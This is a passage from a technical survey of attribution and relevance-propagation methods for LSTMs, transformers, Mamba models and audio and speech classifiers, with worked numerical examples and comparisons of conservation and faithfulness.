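$$c_t = i_t\odot z_t + f_t\odot c_{t-1}.$$

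The signal $z_t$ is the new content, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays. A logistic function produces both gates, so they lie between 0 and 1. The update has the same form as Mamba's recurrence, with $f_t$ in place of the decay $A_t$.

The basic LRP rule covers the sum but not the products, because a product has no separate terms to divide relevance among. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) compares four ways of dividing a product's relevance between the gate and the signal. Signal-take-all gives all of it to the signal, and the equal split gives half to each. Two proportional rules divide it according to the values that enter the gate and the signal, one using signed values and the other absolute values.

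One argument for signal-take-all is that gates control the flow of information rather than carry it. Arras and colleagues also give a formal argument. They expand the relevance around the nearest point where it is zero, and use the first-order terms as the gate's and signal's shares. A logistic gate is never zero, so the product of gate and signal is zero only where the signal is zero. At the nearest such point the gate's value is unchanged, so its first-order term is zero.

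Under this rule, content $p_{t-T} = i_{t-T}z_{t-T}$ that entered the cell $T$ steps ago receives relevance in proportion to

$$(f_t f_{t-1}\cdots f_{t-T+1})\,p_{t-T}.$$

This is the content multiplied by what survived of it, just as in the unrolled Mamba recurrence.

To test the rules, Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs with a single memory cell to add two of the numbers in a sequence. Signal-take-all scores had a correlation of more than 0.999 with both numbers. Equal-split scores had correlations of only 0.29 and 0.51, and about half of the relevance went to positions that did not matter. The equal split also ranked words barely better than random on a sentiment classifier. But signal-take-all did worse on the arithmetic when the LSTM had more memory cells, and Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates had begun to store the numbers too.

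A small game shows how signal-take-all can fail. The player collects coins, which count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM trained to predict the final reward learned to use the moneybag to open the input gate for later coins. Signal-take-all gave the moneybag no relevance, although the coins would not have counted without it. The equal split and the signed proportional rule both gave it relevance. In Mamba, a token that matters only because it changes the step size plays the same role as the moneybag.

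### Normalisation and attention in transformers

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) rewrites Gradient×Input as a propagation rule, so that conservation can be checked layer by layer. Each output $y_j$ of a layer passes the fraction $(x_i/y_j)\,\partial y_j/\partial x_i$ of its relevance back to input $x_i$, and $R(x_i)$ is the sum of the relevance $x_i$ receives.

Many of the failures follow from how a layer's outputs scale with its inputs. If multiplying all of a layer's inputs by $s$ multiplies its outputs by $s^k$, then Gradient×Input multiplies the total relevance by $k$ as it passes back through the layer. A linear layer without a bias has $k=1$ and conserves relevance. A product of two inputs has $k=2$, so the relevance doubles. Normalisation removes the scale of its input, so $k$ is close to 0 and almost all the relevance disappears.

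LayerNorm, the usual normalisation in transformers, subtracts the mean and divides by $\sqrt{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}$. Ali, Schnake and colleagues show that

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\Big)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, only about one part in 100,000 of the relevance gets through. The fix is to treat the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient, which leaves the layer linear. In code, this takes one "detach" call, which keeps a quantity's value but stops the gradient from passing through it.

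An attention head outputs $y_j=\sum_i p_{ij}x_i$, where the weights $p_{ij}$ also depend on the tokens. For centred inputs, Gradient×Input adds an excess of

$$2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j},x)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

to the total. The covariance is between the attention scores $q$ and the token vectors, and it's rarely zero because the scores are computed from those vectors. Ali, Schnake and colleagues again treat the weights as constants. Each token then receives relevance in proportion to $p_{ij}x_i$, and nothing flows back through the scores. This is signal-take-all applied to attention, and they cite the LSTM work as a precedent.

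Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, do not freeze the weights. As *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains, their method also propagates relevance through the softmax and the product of queries and keys. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the softmax rule from Gradient×Input. If relevance $R_i$ arrives at weight $s_i$, the propagation rule above gives the score $q_i$ behind it

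$$R(q_i)=q_i\Big(R_i-s_i\sum_j R_j\Big).$$

The subtraction is there because raising one attention weight lowers the others. A token can therefore receive positive or negative relevance for directing attention. Achtibat et al. report that their explanations are more faithful than those of existing methods for several language models, including Llama 2, and for vision transformers.

Rules for single operations can also be reused in new architectures. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that an automatic-differentiation library records, instead of defining a rule for each named layer.

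### MambaLRP: three corrections to Gradient×Input

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same layer-by-layer check on Mamba and found an extra term in each of three components. For the activation $y=\mathrm{SiLU}(x)=x\,\sigma(x)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}x=\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}y+\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\sigma'(x)\,x^2.$$

The last term can change the sign of a score. At $x=-2$ the SiLU outputs −0.24, but Gradient×Input gives +0.18 if $y$ is the output to explain. Treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant removes that term, so the relevance passes through unchanged. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes the same rule for activations in recurrent networks.

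The recurrence violates conservation because its parameters depend on the input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues first add a copy of the token to the hidden state, which lets them write $C_t$ as a function of the state. With $\theta_t=(A_t,B_t,C_{t-1})$, they obtain

$$R(x_t)+R(h_{t-1})=R(h_t)+R(y_{t-1})+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_t}\Big(\frac{\partial\theta_t}{\partial x_t}x_t+\frac{\partial\theta_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}h_{t-1}\Big).$$

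The last term is the influence of the token and the old state through the parameters. Treating the parameters as constants removes this term and makes each step a linear recurrence. Relevance then splits between the old state and the new token in proportion to $A_th_{t-1}$ and $B_tx_t$. In the earlier three-token example, each token's score is therefore its actual contribution to the output (4, 1.6 and −1), not its implicit attention weight.

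The simple recurrence $h_t=(1-g_t)h_{t-1}+g_tx_t$, with $g_t=\sigma(x_t)$, shows what freezing the gate leaves out. For an old state of 4 and a new token of 2, the gate is 0.88 and the new state is 2.24. Gradient×Input gives the old state 0.48 and the token 1.34, which is 0.42 short of the total. The shortfall comes from the token's effect on the gate, because a larger token would raise $g_t$ and erase more of the old state, which is larger than the token. Freezing $g_t$ raises the token's score to 1.76, so the scores sum to the new state, but they leave out the token's part in erasing the old state.

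The last problem is the output gate, $y=z_Az_B$, where $z_A$ comes from the recurrence and $z_B$ from the gate branch. To undo the doubling that Gradient×Input produces here, MambaLRP treats half of the output as constant:

$$y=0.5\,(z_Az_B)+0.5\,[z_Az_B]_{\text{const}}.$$

For example, if $z_A=2x$ and $z_B=3x$, their product is $y=6x^2$. At $x=1$, the output is 6 and the derivative is 12, so Gradient×Input gives a score of 12. Under the half-constant rule, the derivative is 6, so the score is 6, which equals the output.

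Freezing the gate $z_B$ would also give 6, so conservation is no reason to prefer either rule. The rules distribute relevance differently when the branches depend on different inputs. With $z_A=2x_1$, $z_B=3x_2$ and both inputs at 1, the half-constant rule gives each input 3, whereas freezing the gate gives all 6 to $x_1$. In Mamba, the gate branch depends only on the current token, while the recurrence also depends on earlier ones. The half-constant rule therefore sends half of the relevance at each gate directly to the current position.

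Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prefer this rule because it keeps the direction of the gradient and beat freezing in their removal tests. The same equal split did badly on LSTMs, and the difference may lie in the gates. An LSTM gate can't reach zero or exceed 1, whereas Mamba's gate is a SiLU, which can be zero and can grow without limit. Mamba's gate may therefore carry content of its own, and the formal argument for giving the gate no relevance no longer applies.

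MambaLRP takes its rule for normalisation layers from Ali, Schnake and colleagues. For the convolutions in Vision Mamba, it uses a variant of LRP in which a parameter $\gamma$ gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the unit's output. If the contributions are 6 and −2 and the output is 4, $\gamma=0.25$ raises the 6 to 7.5, and rescaling the total to 4 gives scores of 5.45 and −1.45. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used this variant to reduce noise in the heatmaps, but saw no clear benefit for language models.

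To compute MambaLRP, one adds the detach calls and then runs Gradient×Input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the output for a 130-million-parameter sentiment classifier and for the small Vision Mamba. Gradient×Input violated conservation severely, and MambaLRP restored most of it. They attribute the remaining error to the biases in linear and convolution layers, which absorb relevance that is not assigned to any input.

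### MambaLIFT: attributing a difference without freezing the parameters

MambaLIFT, a preprint method by Kakati and Puhan, propagates relevance through the selection parameters. It extends DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) to VMamba, an image classifier that scans each image in four directions. The network runs once on the input $x$ and once on a reference input $x^0$, and the method attributes the difference $f(x)-f(x^0)$.

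Each value in the network has a change $\Delta$ between the two runs and a multiplier $m$, and its relevance is $m\Delta$. In a linear layer, the multipliers pass back through the weights, and the biases cancel because they are the same in both runs. For a SiLU, the multiplier uses the slope $\Delta y/\Delta x$ between the two runs instead of the gradient.

For a product $y=ab$, the change contains an interaction, $\Delta a\,\Delta b$, which belongs to neither factor alone. MambaLIFT splits it equally:

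$$R_a=b^0\Delta a+\tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b,\qquad R_b=a^0\Delta b+\tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

If $a$ rises from 1 to 2 and $b$ from 1 to 3, the product rises from 1 to 6. Changing $a$ alone adds 1, changing $b$ alone adds 2, and their interaction adds the remaining 2. Splitting the interaction equally attributes 2 of the total change of 5 to $a$ and 3 to $b$.

New content enters the state through a product of three factors, the step size, the input matrix $B_t$ and the token's content. For $y=abc$, the share of $a$ is

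$$R_a=b^0c^0\Delta a+\tfrac12c^0\Delta a\,\Delta b+\tfrac12b^0\Delta a\,\Delta c+\tfrac13\Delta a\,\Delta b\,\Delta c,$$

and the other two shares follow by swapping the letters. Both rules give the Shapley value of the product concerned, although Kakati and Puhan point out that the explanation of the whole network is not a Shapley attribution. The step size also controls the decay, so the method adds its contributions from both routes before passing them further back. Relevance moves from one state to the previous one through the average of the actual and reference decays.

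These rules give a different result from MambaLRP on the simple recurrence above. If the reference token and state are both zero, the reference gate is 0.5 and the reference output is zero, so the difference to attribute is again 2.24.

| Method | Old state | Token, through its content | Token, through the gate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.48 | 1.76 | −0.42 | 1.82 |
| Parameters frozen (MambaLRP) | 0.48 | 1.76 | 0 | 2.24 |
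| Two-factor rule (MambaLIFT) | 1.24 | 1.38 | −0.38 | 2.24 |

MambaLRP ranks the token first, assigning it 1.76 and the old state 0.48. MambaLIFT ranks the old state first, assigning it 1.24 and the token 1.00, because the token erased most of a larger value. Occlusion gives the same ranking as MambaLIFT in this case. Setting the token to zero lowers the output by 0.24, and setting the old state to zero lowers it by 0.48.

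The selection parameters also received relevance in a real model, VMamba-T, the smaller of the two VMamba versions tested. Their relevance was negative in nine of the 14 blocks, while the relevance of the content was positive in all of them. MambaLRP would assign no relevance to selection in any block. But the VMamba versions in these experiments have no output gate, so the comparison does not test the half-constant rule.

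### Conservation audits

Kakati and Puhan measured how far the sum of each method's scores was from the quantity they explain. On VMamba-T, the median relative error was 0.82 for Gradient×Input, 0.31 for MambaLRP and about $10^{-7}$ for MambaLIFT. On the larger VMamba-B, the errors were 0.86, 0.19 and about $2\times10^{-7}$. They also used double-precision arithmetic to compare relevance sums with their targets at 138 points inside VMamba-T and 194 inside VMamba-B. The largest relative error was about $10^{-15}$.

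These numbers are not directly comparable across methods, as Kakati and Puhan caution. Gradient×Input and MambaLRP explain the class score, including any contribution from the biases, whereas MambaLIFT explains a difference in which the biases cancel. VMamba also has more bias terms than the small Vision Mamba in the MambaLRP experiments, because its LayerNorm adds a shift and its blocks contain extra feed-forward layers with biases. Vision Mamba has neither the shift nor these layers. An error of 0.31 on VMamba is therefore compatible with the much better conservation that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found.

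MambaLIFT's rules guarantee an exact sum algebraically, so the tiny error is mainly evidence that the code implements them. That evidence is incomplete, because one of the faults Kakati and Puhan deliberately introduced did not break conservation.

### Different maps with the same total

Conservation constrains only the total of a heatmap's thousands of scores. A rule that gave the whole output to the top-left pixel would satisfy it. Even among more reasonable rules, there is a good deal of freedom in how to distribute the scores. Kakati and Puhan measured this freedom on 1,000 images by changing one rule at a time.

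The table applies several versions of the three-factor rule to a small example in which $a$ rises from 1 to 2, $b$ from 1 to 3 and $c$ from 1 to 2, so the product rises by 11. The last column gives the rank correlation between each version's map and the standard MambaLIFT map on VMamba-T. For that comparison, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the step size, the input matrix and the content.

| Allocation | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Rank correlation |
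|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct three-factor rule | 3.17 | 4.67 | 3.17 | 1 |
| Two-factor rule on $ab$ and $c$, then on $a$ and $b$ | 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.996 |
| Change $a$, then $b$, then $c$ | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.825 |
| Change $c$, then $b$, then $a$ | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.849 |

All four conserve the total. Grouping the factors differently hardly affects the map, but changing them one at a time alters it noticeably, because each interaction then goes to the factor that changes last. Symmetry, which conservation doesn't imply, is a reason to prefer the direct rule, since the network doesn't define an order in which the factors change.

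The choice of decay has a larger effect. Kakati and Puhan replaced the average of the actual and reference decays with one or the other, and adjusted the remaining shares to keep the total the same. The rank correlation with the standard map was 0.94 for the actual decay but 0.54 for the reference decay.

The parameter $\gamma$ in the convolution rule can also change the relevance map without changing the total relevance. In removal tests on the same images, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.15 improved the scores of both MambaLRP and MambaLIFT by more than switching between the two methods did. It is therefore hard to credit a method's score to how it handles the recurrence.

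The reference input has the largest effect. Kakati and Puhan compared the map for each reference with the map for an image of uniform mean colour, with $\gamma$ set to zero.

| Reference input | Difference in class score | Rank correlation with the mean-colour map |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 8.94 | 1 |
| Black | 8.93 | 0.11 |
| White | 8.98 | 0.22 |
| Input blurred by 5 pixels | 5.28 | 0.11 |
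| Input blurred by 10 pixels | 7.76 | 0.19 |
| Input blurred by 20 pixels | 8.53 | 0.30 |
| One noise image | 8.95 | 0.26 |
| Average over four noise images | 8.95 | 0.39 |

The black, white and mean-colour references give almost the same total to explain, but their maps have little in common, partly because a pixel's relevance is its multiplier times its difference from the reference. A black pixel therefore scores exactly zero against a black reference, however much the model relies on it, but can receive a large score against a white one. A blurred reference keeps the broad layout of the picture, so only the finer detail is left to explain.

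MambaLRP has this problem too, even though it has no reference setting. It multiplies the gradient by the normalised pixel value, which is zero for a pixel of exactly the mean colour, so such a pixel always scores zero.

Kakati and Puhan use the average over four noise images in their main experiments, partly because it agreed better with the mean-colour map than a single noise image did. The correlation was still low, at 0.39. The choice of reference also affects conclusions about the model. Across 250 images, MambaLIFT assigned 30% of the class-score difference to VMamba-T's recurrent memory with the noise references, 10% with the mean-colour reference and 56% with the blurred one.

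## How methods are built for audio and speech models

Many audio classifiers are ordinary convolutional networks, so LRP rules developed for images work on them with little change. Choosing the unit of explanation is harder. A method can score individual waveform samples, spectrogram cells, whole sound sources, phonemes or words, and the choice affects both who can understand the result and how the method computes it.

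### Samples and spectrogram cells

Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, applied the basic LRP rule to two types of network trained on AudioMNIST, their collection of 30,000 recordings of spoken English digits by 60 speakers. One type, adapted from the image classifier AlexNet, takes a spectrogram of 227 by 227 cells. The other takes one second of sound as 8,000 waveform samples. They trained both types to recognise the digit and, separately, the speaker's gender.

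The same spectrogram produced different maps for the digit and gender tasks. For gender, most of the relevance lay at low frequencies, which suggested that the network relied on the fundamental frequency of the voice (heard as its pitch) and the harmonics just above it. Becker and colleagues checked this by rescaling the frequency axis so that male voices roughly matched female ones and vice versa. Accuracy fell from 96% to 20%, so the network usually gave the opposite answer. The digit maps were harder to interpret, and Becker and colleagues could not easily connect them to phonemes.

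The waveform maps mainly highlighted samples of large magnitude, partly because the rule, like Gradient×Input, multiplies each sample's value by a factor. *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (2023) instead uses the $\epsilon$ rule in the dense layers and, in the convolutional layers, a rule that follows only positive contributions. This combination absorbs weak and contradictory relevance and gives sparser maps.

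A waveform map can't show which pitch mattered, because every sample mixes all the frequencies present. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) solve this without retraining the network by placing two linear layers in front of it. The first applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites the recording as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the second applies the inverse transform, which restores the recording. The network's output doesn't change, but LRP can now pass relevance back through the inverse transform to the frequencies.

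Let $z_{nk}$ be the amount that frequency $k$ adds to sample $n$, so that $x_n = \sum_k z_{nk}$. With $y_k$ the complex Fourier coefficient and $N$ the number of samples,

$$z_{nk} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big[\mathrm{Re}(y_k)\cos\tfrac{2\pi kn}{N} - \mathrm{Im}(y_k)\sin\tfrac{2\pi kn}{N}\Big], \qquad R_k = \sum_n \frac{z_{nk}}{x_n}\,R_n.$$

For example, take a recording of two samples, 3 and 1. Its Fourier transform has a constant part, which adds 2 to both samples, and an alternating part, which adds 1 to the first and −1 to the second. Suppose LRP assigns the samples relevances of 3 and 2.

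| | From sample 1 | From sample 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant part | $(2/3)\cdot 3 = 2$ | $(2/1)\cdot 2 = 4$ | 6 |
| Alternating part | $(1/3)\cdot 3 = 1$ | $(-1/1)\cdot 2 = -2$ | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The total stays at 5 because each sample's shares add up to 1, and the same holds for a recording of any length. (The propagation formulas printed in the paper omit the factor $1/\sqrt N$, without which this example would total 7.07.) The formula divides by $x_n$, so to handle samples at or near zero, Vielhaben and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator and count 0/0 as zero. A sample at a zero crossing therefore passes no relevance to any frequency, even if two strong waves cancel out there.

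The method also works with a transform over short windows, which gives a map of relevance over time and frequency. The total relevance is the same for any choice of windows, but the relevance of each stretch of time stays within that stretch only if the windows don't overlap. In practice, this requires rectangular windows, whose sharp edges spread energy to frequencies that the sound does not contain.

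For a network that recognises a speaker's gender from the waveform, the ordinary LRP map of a female voice spread relevance evenly over the loud part of the recording. The frequency map had clear peaks at the fundamental, between 180 and 200 hertz, and at its harmonics. Vielhaben and colleagues also compared this network with one trained directly on frequencies. The correlation between the two networks' frequency maps was only 0.43, because the waveform network used the first harmonics as well as the fundamental, while the frequency-trained one relied mostly on the fundamental.

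Some newer methods mask frequencies instead of propagating relevance. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes two predecessors. FreqRISE hides random sets of frequencies, which takes many runs and often produces noisy maps. FLEXtime learns a mask over frequency bands but assumes the sound's frequency content stays constant over time. The 2026 method learns a mask over both time and frequency.

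### Sound sources and explanations that can be heard

Several methods return a sound instead of a heatmap. The earliest of these, audioLIME, builds on a general method called LIME. LIME switches parts of an input on and off, records the model's output each time and fits a linear model to the results. Each weight in the linear model is the score for one part of the input.

SLIME, an earlier version of LIME for music, used rectangles of the spectrogram as the parts. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) object in *audioLIME* that rectangles ignore the overlap between sounds, and that a single sound may occupy several separate regions of a spectrogram. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) points out that image segmentation treats each cell as if it belonged to only one component.

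audioLIME therefore first runs a source separator, a program that splits a recording into estimates of, for instance, piano, drums, vocals and bass. It also cuts the recording into time segments, so four sources and five segments give 20 parts. To switch parts off, it mixes only the remaining ones and feeds the result to the model. Haunschmid and colleagues fit the linear model to $2^{14}$ such mixtures, and the explanation is the sound of the highest-scoring parts.

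Suppose a music tagger gives "rock" a score of 0.9 for a full recording, 0.7 for the drums alone, 0.3 for the vocals alone and 0.1 for silence. A linear model fits these values exactly, with weights of 0.6 for the drums and 0.2 for the vocals. But if the tagger gives 0.9 only when both are present and 0.1 otherwise, the best linear fit gives each a weight of 0.4, which doesn't show that the high score requires both. Haunschmid and colleagues mention a different limitation, which is that source separators handle only a few types of source and may introduce artefacts.

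*Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) uses non-negative matrix factorisation instead of predefined sources. The factorisation approximates a spectrogram $X$ as a product $WH$. Each of the $K$ columns of $W$ is a spectral pattern, such as the set of frequencies in a beep, and the matching row of $H$ gives the pattern's strength at each moment. The method learns $W$ from the training data and then keeps it fixed.

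They then train a second network, the interpreter, to read the classifier's hidden layers and output the activations $H$. A small additional module averages $H$ over time with learned weights and uses the resulting vector $z$ to predict the classifier's output. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\,\Theta(H)\big) + \alpha\,\lVert X - WH\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\lVert H\rVert_1.$$

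The first term is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output $f(x)$ and the module's prediction $\Theta(H)$, which trains the module to imitate the classifier. The second makes the patterns reproduce the recording, and the third favours using few patterns. The classifier doesn't change.

The relevance of pattern $k$ for class $c$ is its contribution $z_k\theta_{c,k}$ to the module's class score, divided by the largest absolute contribution. If three patterns contribute 6, −1 and 2, their relevance is 1, −0.17 and 0.33, and a threshold of 0.2 keeps the first and third. The method then keeps the share of each spectrogram cell that comes from the selected patterns. If the three patterns add 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 to a cell, the first and third account for 0.9 of the 1.2, so the method keeps 75% of the cell's value. An inverse transform with the original recording's phase turns the result into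 sound.

Parekh and colleagues stress that their method differs from source separation. If a classifier recognises an alarm from only part of its sound, the explanation should contain only that part. But the relevance scores describe the module that imitates the classifier, so they explain the classifier only to the extent that both produce the same outputs for the same reasons. A later paper, *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2023), extends the design to classifiers built to be interpretable from the start.

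### Masks trained against the classifier

L-MAC, which Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, introduced, drops the dictionary and the imitating module. A decoder reads the four deepest representations of the classifier, $h$, and outputs a mask $M$ that selects parts of the spectrogram. The classifier then processes both the selected part and the remainder. With $\hat y$ the classifier's original decision, the loss is

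$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{in}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(M\odot X),\hat y\big) - \lambda_{out}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f((1-M)\odot X),\hat y\big) + \lambda_s\lVert M\rVert_1.$$

The first term is small when the selected part leads to the same decision. The second rewards the decoder when the remainder does not lead to that decision. The third penalises large masks.

The penalty on mask size is essential. Suppose a mask selects part of the recording, and the classifier gives the original class a probability of 0.9 on this part and 0.1 on the remainder. With both weights at 1, the first two terms of the loss add up to $0.11 - 2.30 = -2.19$. A mask that selects everything leaves only silence outside. If the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.9 on the full recording and 0.02 on silence, the terms add up to $0.11 - 3.91 = -3.80$, which is a lower loss. Paissan and colleagues write that the second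 term encourages smaller masks, but here it favours the largest one, and only the third term, the size penalty, counteracts this.

Many classifiers use a mel spectrogram, which compresses the frequency axis and can't be turned back into sound exactly. L-MAC therefore applies its mask to the uncompressed spectrogram and recomputes the classifier's features from the result. To produce the explanation, it converts the masked spectrogram to sound using the phase of the original recording.

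An optional second stage of training adds the term $\lambda_g\lVert M\odot X - X\rVert$, which improves the quality of the selected sound by pulling it towards the full recording. This term does not involve the classifier. To limit the damage to faithfulness, Paissan and colleagues apply it only to recordings whose mask already closely resembles the recording's spectrogram.

The loss needs a fixed list of classes, which zero-shot classifiers don't have. A model such as CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP, compares a recording with any captions the user supplies and chooses the most similar one. Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers*, therefore train the decoder to preserve similarities instead of a decision:

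$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i,j}\big\lVert t_i^\top a_j - t_i^\top f_a\big(M(t_i,h_j)\odot X_j\big)\big\rVert + \lambda_1\lVert M(t_i,h_j)\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\sum_i D(X_i).$$

Here $t_i$ is the vector of caption $i$, $a_j$ is the vector of recording $j$, and $f_a$ is the audio encoder. The decoder also takes the caption as input, so each caption gets its own mask. If "a dog barking" has a similarity of 0.7 with the recording and "a siren" has 0.1, the masked versions of the recording should keep those values.

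The last term, $D$, prevents the decoder from giving every caption the same mask by making the masked versions of a recording as similar to one another as their captions are. However, it rewards different masks for "dog" and "siren" even if the audio encoder used the same part of the recording to score both. The loss also has no counterpart to L-MAC's second term, so it does not measure what remains outside the mask.

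The main objection to trained masks is that the decoder may learn to select sounds that seem right instead of those the classifier used. After training on thousands of recordings, it could return the whole bark for every "dog" decision, even if the classifier used only the first few milliseconds. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *SPES* that such explanations depend on how well the explainer can learn and can be influenced by biased training patterns.

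The losses offer some protection against this problem, but neither rules it out. In both Listen to Interpret and L-MAC, the training target is the classifier's own output, even when it is wrong. L-MAC also passes the masked sound back through the classifier during training, whereas Listen to Interpret produces its sound only afterwards. However, a decoder that simply extracts barks would still do well on both of L-MAC's classification terms, because a complete bark would usually preserve the "dog" decision and removing the bark would usually change it. The size penalty favours a shorter extract, but someone has to choose the penalty's strength. Paissan and colleagues therefore also check whether the masks change when they randomise the classifier's weights.

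### Phonemes and words

Attribution methods for speech can use linguistic units such as phonemes. In *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024) chose phonemes because nobody knows in advance what a good explanation of a fake voice should highlight. In an easier case, a detector of short noise bursts, the attribution map clearly highlighted the noise. But removing the highlighted cells left enough noise for the detector to recognise, so the map got a poor faithfulness score. They concluded that the explanation should cover the whole object, and that in speech the phoneme can serve as the object.

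The method starts from any attribution map, such as one from Integrated Gradients. A speech recogniser estimates the phoneme in each time frame, and consecutive frames with the same phoneme form a segment. The method discards small scores, sums or averages the rest within each segment, and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring segments. The final mask includes all frequencies in those segments, so the explanation loses any detail about pitch.

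How the scores are pooled can change the ranking of phonemes. If one phoneme has scores of 3 in two frames and another has scores of 1 in ten frames, averaging ranks the first higher and summing ranks the second higher. Gupta and colleagues averaged for one speech generator and summed for another, because those choices gave more faithful maps. They also took absolute values for only one generator. Phoneme boundaries add further error, since the recogniser gets about a quarter of phonemes wrong.

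Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023) apply occlusion to whole words in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*. They use a transcription system to find where each word starts and ends, set the waveform to zero between those points, and record the drop in the probability of the class being explained.

For the command "Turn up the bedroom heat", a classifier based on the speech model wav2vec 2.0 correctly identified the action, object and location. The scores were as follows.

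| Class explained | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

Occlusion scores can add up to more than 1, and those for the location add up to 1.42. For the action, "the" scores higher than "turn", perhaps because the sudden silence disrupted the model's prediction or the silenced span included part of a neighbouring word.

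Words don't capture everything in speech, so Pastor and colleagues also change the pitch, speed, background noise and reverberation of the whole recording and average the drop in probability. For this command, noise lowered the probability of the location by 0.97, whereas changes in pitch had almost no effect. These scores are not strictly attributions, because they are assigned to properties of the recording rather than parts of it. They measure how sensitive the model is to a change, not what it used in the original recording.

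The best unit of audio for attribution depends on the task. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) found in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* that standard attribution methods are generally unreliable for speech, except for hiding whole words in tasks that depend on words.

### Generated transcripts and translations

Fucci and colleagues report that earlier attribution methods for speech recognition did not account for the text generated so far. Their method, SPES, produces two maps for each output token, one over the spectrogram and one over the preceding tokens.

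For the first map, SPES groups neighbouring spectrogram cells with similar energy into patches, so that a patch can follow the shape of a formant, a band of frequencies that helps to distinguish vowels. It uses three levels of detail, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of speech. For transcription, the number of patches stops increasing once a recording reaches 7.5 seconds, because more patches would require too many runs. A ten-second recording therefore gets 3,750 patches at the middle level, and they are larger on average than those in a shorter recording.

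SPES then creates 20,000 versions of the spectrogram, each with about half of the patches set to zero. After the usual normalisation, zero is the recording's average energy, not silence. The models in the experiments had seen similar gaps during training, so the masking meets Madsen and colleagues' requirement that training should prepare a model for the altered input. For the second map, SPES leaves the sound intact and sets the vectors of randomly chosen earlier tokens to zero in 2,000 runs.

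The effect of run $i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $r_i$ between the original and altered probabilities of all possible next tokens. The score of a cell or earlier token is the average effect of the runs that hid it:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,(1-M_i)}{\sum_i (1-M_i)},$$

where $M_i$ is 0 for hidden parts and 1 for the others. Suppose that hiding patch A has an effect of 1.8, hiding patch B has an effect of 0.2, and hiding both has an effect of 2.2. Patch A gets a score of 2.0 and patch B gets 1.2, because B shares the credit for the run in which both were missing. Scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing patches within a map.

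Fucci and colleagues compare all the probabilities because a vocabulary has thousands of tokens and the system doesn't always choose the most likely one. They found this more faithful than using the chosen token's probability alone. But the divergence is never negative, so a patch that suppressed the chosen word can score as highly as one that supported it. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) adapts SPES to explain why the model chose one word over another. It combines the probabilities of a word's tokens and scores how each change affects the chosen word relative to the alternative.

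The map of earlier tokens shows dependencies that the sound can't explain. For example, the highest score for a closing bracket often went to the opening bracket. In German translations, "zu" often depended on an earlier "um", the other half of the same construction. It is less clear whether the two maps show how much the model relied on sound compared with text. SPES standardises each map to the same mean and spread before putting both on a common scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying every text score by ten would therefore leave the final maps unchanged, although Fucci and colleagues present the common scale as showing relative importance.

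*Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) applies SPES to the acoustic cues of individual speech sounds and keeps only the top 3% of cells, a cutoff chosen by inspecting the maps.

### Speech foundation models and audio language models

SPES is slow, and its computing time grows with the square of the recording's length. *Listening with Attention* (2026) offers LEAF-X, which needs less computation and uses the attention that large speech models already compute. In Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, each output token attends to the time frames produced by the audio encoder. LEAF-X converts these frames to times in the recording and returns one score per frame for each token. For language models that read sound as a series of audio tokens, it uses the attention to those tokens in the same way.

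One variant also weights the attention by how sensitive the output is to it, which needs an extra backward pass per token or batch of tokens. Another measures the effect of layers' attention by removing it, which needs up to one extra run per layer for each token. All variants assign scores only along the time axis, so they can't distinguish two sounds that occur at the same moment.

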